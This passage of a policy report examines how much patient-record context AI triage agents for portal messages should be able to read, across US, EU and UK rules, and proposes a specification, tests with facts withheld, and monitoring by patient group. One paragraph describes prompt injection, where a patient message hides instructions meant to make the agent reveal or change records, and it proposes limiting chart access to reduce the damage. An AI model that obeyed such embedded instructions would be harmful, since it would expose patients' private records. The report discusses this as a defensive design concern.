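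The exception doesn't mention use inside the clinic, so the clinic must decide which roles need which kinds of information. It can decide that doctors and nurses need the entire record, an example given in federal guidance. It could also decide that triage software needs the problem list, medicines and recent procedures. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the clinic needs a contract that requires the vendor to protect the data, and the minimum-necessary standard applies to what the vendor receives. These requirements involve some paperwork, but they don't prevent the agent from checking for chemotherapy. Some records have stronger protection. For instance, addiction treatment programs generally need a patient's written consent before sharing that patient's records.

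Other federal rules encourage access to records. ONC's rules against information blocking penalize record vendors and others who obstruct the exchange of records without good reason, and HTI-5 did not change them. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government issued a final HIPAA rule that sets a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records and provides for free transfers to personal health apps. The 2021 proposal for that rule would also have relaxed the minimum-necessary standard for coordinating an individual patient's care, so the limit on internal use may loosen too.

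The transfers matter most for consumer chatbots. HIPAA doesn't normally cover a chatbot company that isn't working for a clinic or insurer, so the company can't request a chart as a treating provider would, and the patient has to send it. A patient with a fever tonight can't wait fifteen days for her record, but if she had connected it when she began chemotherapy, the chatbot would already have it.

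### What would a clinic with the portal agent have to prove?

Suppose the agent comes from an outside vendor and still reads only messages. The clinic's own burden under each set of rules would look roughly like this:

| Rules | What the clinic would have to show | Would the agent have to know about the chemotherapy? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | It follows the maker's instructions, supplies suitable inputs, and has trained people who can overrule the agent | Only if the maker's instructions call for treatment data |
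| EU device law | The agent is certified for this use | Only if the certified use depends on it |
| FDA device rules | Very little, since the maker answers to the FDA | Not by any fixed rule, though a reviewer could ask |
| US nondiscrimination rule | It has made reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | No |
| HIPAA | It has set the agent's access and has a contract with the vendor | No, but the agent may read it |
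| NHS safety standards in England | It has assessed the hazards and controls them | Only if the clinic lists the missing fact as a hazard and chooses this remedy |
| GDPR, in the EU and UK versions | It has a legal basis, has assessed the privacy risks, and uses data that are adequate but not excessive | Arguably, because of "adequate" |

The American clinic has to demonstrate the least. After December 28, no federal rule will even require its record vendor to disclose whether a triage tool uses health-status data. The English clinic has the most immediate duty because it must assess the hazards before it switches the agent on.

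The GDPR offers the best legal argument that the agent must read the chart, but it is untried here and would be awkward to enforce because a privacy regulator would have to rule on how much medical information is enough to judge a fever, which is a clinical question. Medical bodies already answer such questions for staff, in protocols that tell nurses to ask about recent chemotherapy when a patient reports a fever. The rules in the table don't oblige a clinic to hold its software to the same protocol.

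## What access to patient context should oversight require?

A fever protocol requires nurses to check for recent chemotherapy and specifies how to act on the answer. The equivalent for software is a context-access requirement, a rule specifying which patient facts a triage system must be able to read and what it must do when it can't. A regulator could write one in at least four ways. It could forbid ranking without access to a fixed minimum of the patient's record. It could require more access for systems that can do more harm. It could limit errors and alerts and let developers choose the inputs. Or it could let a system without context raise a patient's priority but never lower it.

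### A fixed minimum of the record

One argument for requiring a fixed minimum of patient context is that no model can distinguish the two patients with sore calves when their requests use identical words. A regulator who allows ranking on words alone therefore accepts foreseeable errors. A minimum is also easy to inspect. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether an agent can open the medicines list, whereas counting missed emergencies takes months and is only possible after some patients have been harmed.

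The closest thing to public support for this view comes from a vendor. Sully.ai's *Implementing AI Triage in Your ED* tells hospital leaders that they are not ready for AI triage unless their record software can exchange data in both directions with an outside product. This advice is more about making a product work than about safety.

A system can have a fact and still not use it, which is the main weakness of a fixed minimum. In Gatto's test, adding the record hardly changed how well models sorted messages. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* describes a system designed for people recovering from surgery, so no chart was needed to establish that blood clots were a risk. The system handled 12 of 14 life-threatening cases correctly, but one of the two it got wrong was a patient with one hot, swollen, painful leg.

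A strict ban on triage without the patient's chart could also leave some patients worse off. Kaiser's Smart Messaging Tool reads only the message, yet after it launched, clinicians read high-acuity messages much sooner. The new hub of clinicians may explain much of that, but a ban would have removed the tool without replacing it. People with thin records, such as new patients and those treated elsewhere, would suffer most if the software had to leave their messages unsorted. A better rule would require the system to attempt the look-up and report the result. It should also treat a nearly empty chart as unread, because "no chemotherapy recorded" may only mean that another hospital gave it.

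Records can also mislead. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff can copy a phrase like "poor historian" from one note to the next, so later teams see it too. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested how such language skews models' decisions. One of its notes describes a man with sickle cell disease and severe pain as "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". The minimum context should therefore be specific, dated facts, such as a drug, an operation or a diagnosis, without staff opinions. An agent could still search free-text notes for facts such as recent chemotherapy, much as COMPOSER-LLM searched them for signs of sepsis.

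### More access for systems that can do more harm

It makes sense to require that triage software have access to more patient context when it has more freedom to act or when its mistakes are more dangerous. A missing fact does little damage if a nurse reads every message within the hour anyway, but it can be fatal if the software answers the patient and closes the message. The EU's risk classes are based on similar logic, though they aren't tied to particular patient facts.

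Some health systems already restrict what the software may do. At Texas Health Physicians Group, physicians must open, review and sign off on each communication before it goes to the patient, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Patient Portal Messages Spiked After 2020; AI May Help*. Vanderbilt Health's portal assistant uses nursing protocols to ask follow-up questions but gives no medical advice.

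A full version of the rule might look like this:

| What the system may do | What a missing fact can cost | Access to require |
|---|---|---|
| Sort messages by subject, while staff read all of them promptly | A short delay | The message only |
| Reorder the queue | Hours of delay for a patient near the bottom | The few facts that could make the complaint an emergency |
| Reply to the patient or close the message | The patient may never reach a clinician | The same facts, plus the patient's answer to a fixed question |
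| Page a clinician | Mostly staff time | Facts that would make the page pointless, such as comfort care |

This approach also helps small clinics, because a clinic that can't afford a connection to its record software could still use a tool that sorts by subject. The model need not cost much. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a small triage model, trained on about 2,800 artificial messages, that a clinic could run on its own computers. It scored 0.81 (macro-F1) for urgency, compared with 0.30 for a small language model given only instructions. But the test messages were artificial too, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform with real patients. For most small clinics, the connection and the safety checks will probably cost more than the model.

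It is hard to judge how much freedom a system has in practice, because even one line of advice that staff can overrule can change their decisions. Doctors tested breathless patients for lung clots less often when the triage note mentioned heart failure. If nurses almost never open the chart after seeing the label "routine", that label is in effect the final decision. A clinic can measure how much nurses rely on the labels by adding a few deliberately mislabeled test messages each month and counting how many the nurses correct.

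More access also increases the harm someone could do by taking control of the agent. Anyone with a portal account can write to it, and a message could contain hidden instructions meant to make it reveal or change records. In a clinic with 20,000 patients, an agent with free access to every chart puts all 20,000 at risk. Suppose instead that a separate program looks up six chosen facts, only for the patient whose account sent the message, and the language model can't choose whose chart to open. If 100 patients write in a day, a one-day breach exposes at most 600 facts about 100 people. That is still serious, because those facts could reveal who is having chemotherapy.

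The same design resolves most of the privacy objection, since the software receives only the information it needs for the complaint. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* similarly recommends passing on only "validated, role-appropriate summaries" of information that patients enter themselves.

### Limits on errors, with inputs left to the developer

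Access to a patient's chart doesn't help the patient if the system still misses their emergency. A regulator could therefore limit under-triage and alert load directly and let developers choose how to meet those limits. Developers might find that asking one well-chosen question works better than reading the whole record.

IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is a precedent. It was the first AI device that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a doctor. Its main trial set targets in advance of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity, and the device reached 87.2% and 90.7%. Basu and colleagues modeled their 80% targets for message triage on that trial.

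In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi and colleagues (2026) call for results broken down by patient group and for surveillance after launch. They report that patients in England sent general practices 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. Yet a review they cite found 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patient data from primary care. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* also argues for judging these systems on safety, not on how plausible they sound.

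The regulator's limit on under-triage should apply to the share of urgent patients whom the system misses, rather than the share of all messages. Suppose the limit is 3% of all messages, about the rate in Kaiser's audit. If 1,000 people write about a sore throat and mild fever, and only the 10 who have had recent chemotherapy need urgent care, a system that reassures all 1,000 under-triages 1% of them and passes, although it misses every urgent patient.

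But urgent patients are rare, so that share is hard to measure, especially in small groups. In the test by Basu and colleagues, 62 of the 1,679 patients were Hispanic. If hazards were as common among them as among everyone else, they sent about 6 of the 165 hazardous messages. The researchers considered any group with fewer than 30 hazards too small for reliable conclusions. Collecting 30 from a group that makes up this share of patients would take nearly 10,000 messages in total, almost two years' worth for a clinic that gets 100 clinical messages a week.

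The choice of test cases matters too. Basu and colleagues gave each language model eight similar messages that physicians had labeled. This raised GPT-5.5's sensitivity from 85% to 100% on 41 cases written by physicians, but lowered it from 32% to 26% on the 2,000 real messages, partly because the model flagged fewer messages overall. A regulator who relied on the physician-written cases would have approved a change that made the system miss more real hazards.

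Averages can also hide unequal treatment. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 teams of language models triaged emergency cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. In 57 of 60 runs, the team rated the Black patient's case as more urgent, and in the other three race made no difference. The researchers argue that such a team can pass checks on accuracy and group averages while treating otherwise identical patients differently. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Basu reports that nurses at Kaiser's triage desks under-rated the urgency of Black patients' cases about 19% more often than white patients' cases.

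An accuracy limit would not have stopped the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, because that mistake improved its score. But strict limits could push developers to look for whatever information their tools need, which a list of required inputs can't do. Among the tools that Basu and colleagues tested, catching 80% of hazards meant flagging at least about 650 of every 1,000 messages. If a regulator required 80% sensitivity and allowed only 200 flags per 1,000, none of these tools would qualify. Developers would have to find more information, most obviously in the patient's chart.

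### Raise a patient's priority, but never lower it

A system that sees only a patient's words has good grounds to raise the patient's priority but much weaker grounds to lower it. "Crushing chest pain" is enough to show that a patient may be in danger, but a patient who reports "a bit of a sore throat" could be in danger too. Martha's Rule already works in only one direction, which is to escalate care.

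The developers of an emergency triage prototype accept more precautionary checks for the usual reason that underestimating a patient's risk can be fatal, while overestimating it may only mean extra tests, according to a 2026 article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Symptom checkers for the public also tend to favor sensitivity over specificity, according to Ashour and colleagues.

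Taken alone, this reasoning leads to flagging almost everything. Let p be the probability that a message is hazardous, and suppose that missing a hazard is k times as bad as a false alarm. The expected cost of ignoring the message is k × p, and the expected cost of flagging it is 1 − p. The system should therefore flag the message if

p > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

One of the tools that Basu and colleagues tested weights a miss 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, so it should flag any message with more than a 1 in 26 (3.8%) chance of being hazardous. Of all the messages, 8.2% were hazardous, so even one picked at random is above that cut-off. The tool flagged 914 of every 1,000 messages and caught 93% of the hazards. Among the 244 messages that at most one of 13 tools had flagged, 10 (4.1%) were hazardous, which is still above the cut-off. To set a message aside safely, the system needs information that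 lowers the probability of a hazard below the cut-off, and the message's words alone rarely provide it.

#### Raising one patient delays another

DIHI reports that triage nurses in Duke's endocrinology division deal with hundreds of portal messages a week. Suppose a nurse starts the day with 100 messages, reads them in order and spends five minutes on each. The message from the woman with the sore throat is 80th, so the nurse would open it after 395 minutes, or 6 hours and 35 minutes. If software moves it to the front, the woman waits 395 minutes less, but the 79 people she passes each wait five minutes longer, so the total wait stays the same.

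Delaying other messages by five minutes each is worthwhile if it means finding a dangerous infection, but the delay grows when the software moves many messages at once. The table applies two results from Basu and colleagues to this inbox, assuming that no new messages arrive and that hazards are randomly distributed within each part of the queue.

| Rule | Messages moved up | Hazards among them | Average wait, hazards moved up | Average wait, other hazards | Average wait, all hazards |
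|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0 | None | Does not apply | 4 h 8 min | 4 h 8 min |
| Stricter tool | 22 | 42% | 53 min | 5 h 3 min | 3 h 17 min |
| High-sensitivity tool | 73 | 86% | 3 h | 7 h 10 min | 3 h 36 min |

The high-sensitivity tool catches twice as many hazardous messages as the stricter one, but the average hazardous message waits 19 minutes longer because so many false alarms are ahead of it. The hazardous messages it misses wait three hours longer than they would with no ranking. Basu and colleagues intended clinicians to review every flagged message, which helps only if the clinic has enough staff to do so quickly.

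When staff time is fixed, a "never lower" rule can apply to what the software tells the patient and whether it closes the message, but not to the patient's place in the queue. A clinic can also limit how many messages the software moves up. It could reserve the nurse's first hour for 12 of these messages and use an automatic question, which takes no nurse time, to help choose them.

### A specification for a portal-message agent

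For an agent that reorders the inbox and answers some messages itself, oversight should require more access to patient context when the agent could do more harm. Software that could turn a sick patient away should have access to facts from the chart, but simpler tools should still be allowed without it. Oversight should also set limits on errors, because a system may not use the facts it can read, and should forbid the system from reassuring a patient when a needed fact is missing.

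The specification below applies these ideas. It is a synthesis, and no regulator or medical body has issued it. Its clinical details are illustrative, and a clinic's own doctors would have to decide on them.

| Fact to read | When the message mentions | Oldest acceptable copy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy or another treatment that weakens the immune system, past three months | Fever, chills, sore throat | One day | Known medical danger; the three months are judgment |
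| Operation or hospital stay, past three months | Leg pain, breathlessness, fever, wound problems | Live | Known medical danger; the three months are judgment |
| Intensive care, past 30 days | Any new symptom | Live | Kaiser's audit found 37% more under-triage |
| Insulin or a sulfonylurea | Confusion, shaking, vomiting, fainting | One day | Kaiser's audit found 30% more under-triage |
| Blood thinner | Head injury, bleeding, black stools | One day | Judgment; the audit found only 3% more under-triage |
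| Pregnancy, or a birth in the past six weeks | Headache, bleeding, swelling, breathlessness | One day | Judgment |

The age limits are also a matter of judgment. An overnight copy is usually recent enough for chemotherapy, because the white cell count typically takes a week or more to reach its lowest point, but not for a patient who left the hospital this morning. The agent should also check when a person last reviewed the entry. A medicines list that nobody has checked for a year should count as unread, even if the software copied it a minute ago.

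Some facts, such as a flu shot that morning, make a message less urgent. The agent should use them only after it has read every listed fact that could make the same complaint more urgent. Otherwise, it might attribute a fever to the vaccine in a patient who is also having chemotherapy.

### When a fact is missing

A notice beside the agent's label should show the nurse what the agent could not read. For the woman with the sore throat, it might read, "Routine based on message wording. Could not check for cancer treatment, record offline." The notice should distinguish "checked, none recorded" from "could not check". The FDA's guidance recommends showing missing inputs, but no one has tested whether nurses act on such notices. Evidence on alarm fatigue suggests that nurses would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every message, so it should appear only when the missing fact could change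 the urgency.

The agent should then follow the fallback order described earlier and keep the message open until it has the missing fact. Before sending self-care advice for a fever, it should ask about cancer treatment even if the chart shows none, since the chart may not include care from another hospital. Some evidence supports each step, but the order is a matter of judgment.

For every message, the agent should log which facts it asked for, what it received, how old the data were, which version of the software ran, what it decided, and whether a nurse changed the decision. The clinic should link that log to what happened next, such as a visit, an emergency or a hospital stay. *Unseen Insights*, a study of messages to eye doctors, could not verify how urgent the messages were because it had no link to appointments or charts. The log can also reveal misuse, such as the software opening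 the chart of someone who hasn't written. Since the log contains sensitive data, it should, where possible, point to chart entries instead of copying them.

### Tests with each fact withheld

Before launch, the vendor should collect past messages in which one of the listed facts made the case urgent, and run each message in three ways:

1. With the fact available, the agent should move the message up.
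2. With the fact marked as unreadable, it should show the notice and ask the patient or call in a nurse.
3. With the fact deleted, so that the chart looks complete, it should still ask its fixed question before giving any advice.

The third run imitates a thin or wrong record, which is the hardest problem for the agent to notice by itself.

At 95% confidence, an agent that fails none of 50 cases for a given fact could still have a true failure rate as high as 6%. With 300 cases, that limit falls to about 1%. Few clinics could find 300 such messages, so vendors or groups of clinics would have to collect them. Gleason, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, describes a secure test environment in which clinical teams can try out AI for portal messages before connecting it to the live record.

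The evidence for this kind of test is fairly strong. In the tests that withheld information, models often failed to recognize that a fact was missing. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled missing data in emergency triage better than older machine learning models did. But a model that guesses well can have a good average score and still wrongly reassure the one patient who had chemotherapy. The number of cases and the pass mark are matters of judgment.

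The vendor should also test facts that should make no difference, such as a remark that the patient is a frequent visitor. These tests need careful wording. UT Southwestern reports one comparison that replaced "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second phrase carries more stigma, but it also indicates a higher risk of serious infection, so a good triage system should respond to it.

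### Monitoring under-triage by patient group

After launch, the clinic needs to find urgent messages that the agent rated as routine. If 1% of the messages rated routine are urgent, a clinician who reviews 100 randomly chosen charts a month will find about one. It is more efficient to start with patients who went to an emergency department or hospital within three days of writing, then add a smaller random sample to catch people who got care elsewhere or none at all. The three-day window is based on judgment, but there is better evidence for checking locally. Wong and colleagues found that the same sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems.

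The clinic should compare the results by race, language, age, sex, type of insurance and how much the chart contains, as well as by combinations of these. In the Kaiser audit, according to Basu, nurses under-rated Black men 41% more often than white women. The clinic should also track how many messages the agent moves up and how many of those prove urgent, so that the agent doesn't reduce misses simply by moving up too many that aren't urgent.

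These comparisons will often be unclear because the numbers are small. Suppose the agent misses 8 of 80 urgent messages from English speakers (10%) and 4 of 20 from everyone else (20%). Even if the true rate were 10% in both groups, chance alone would produce four or more misses in the smaller group about one time in eight. The clinic could pool its data with others that use the same agent, but it shouldn't wait for that before checking the four cases in the log. If in all four the agent asked about chemotherapy in English and got no answer, the clinic can translate the question that week.
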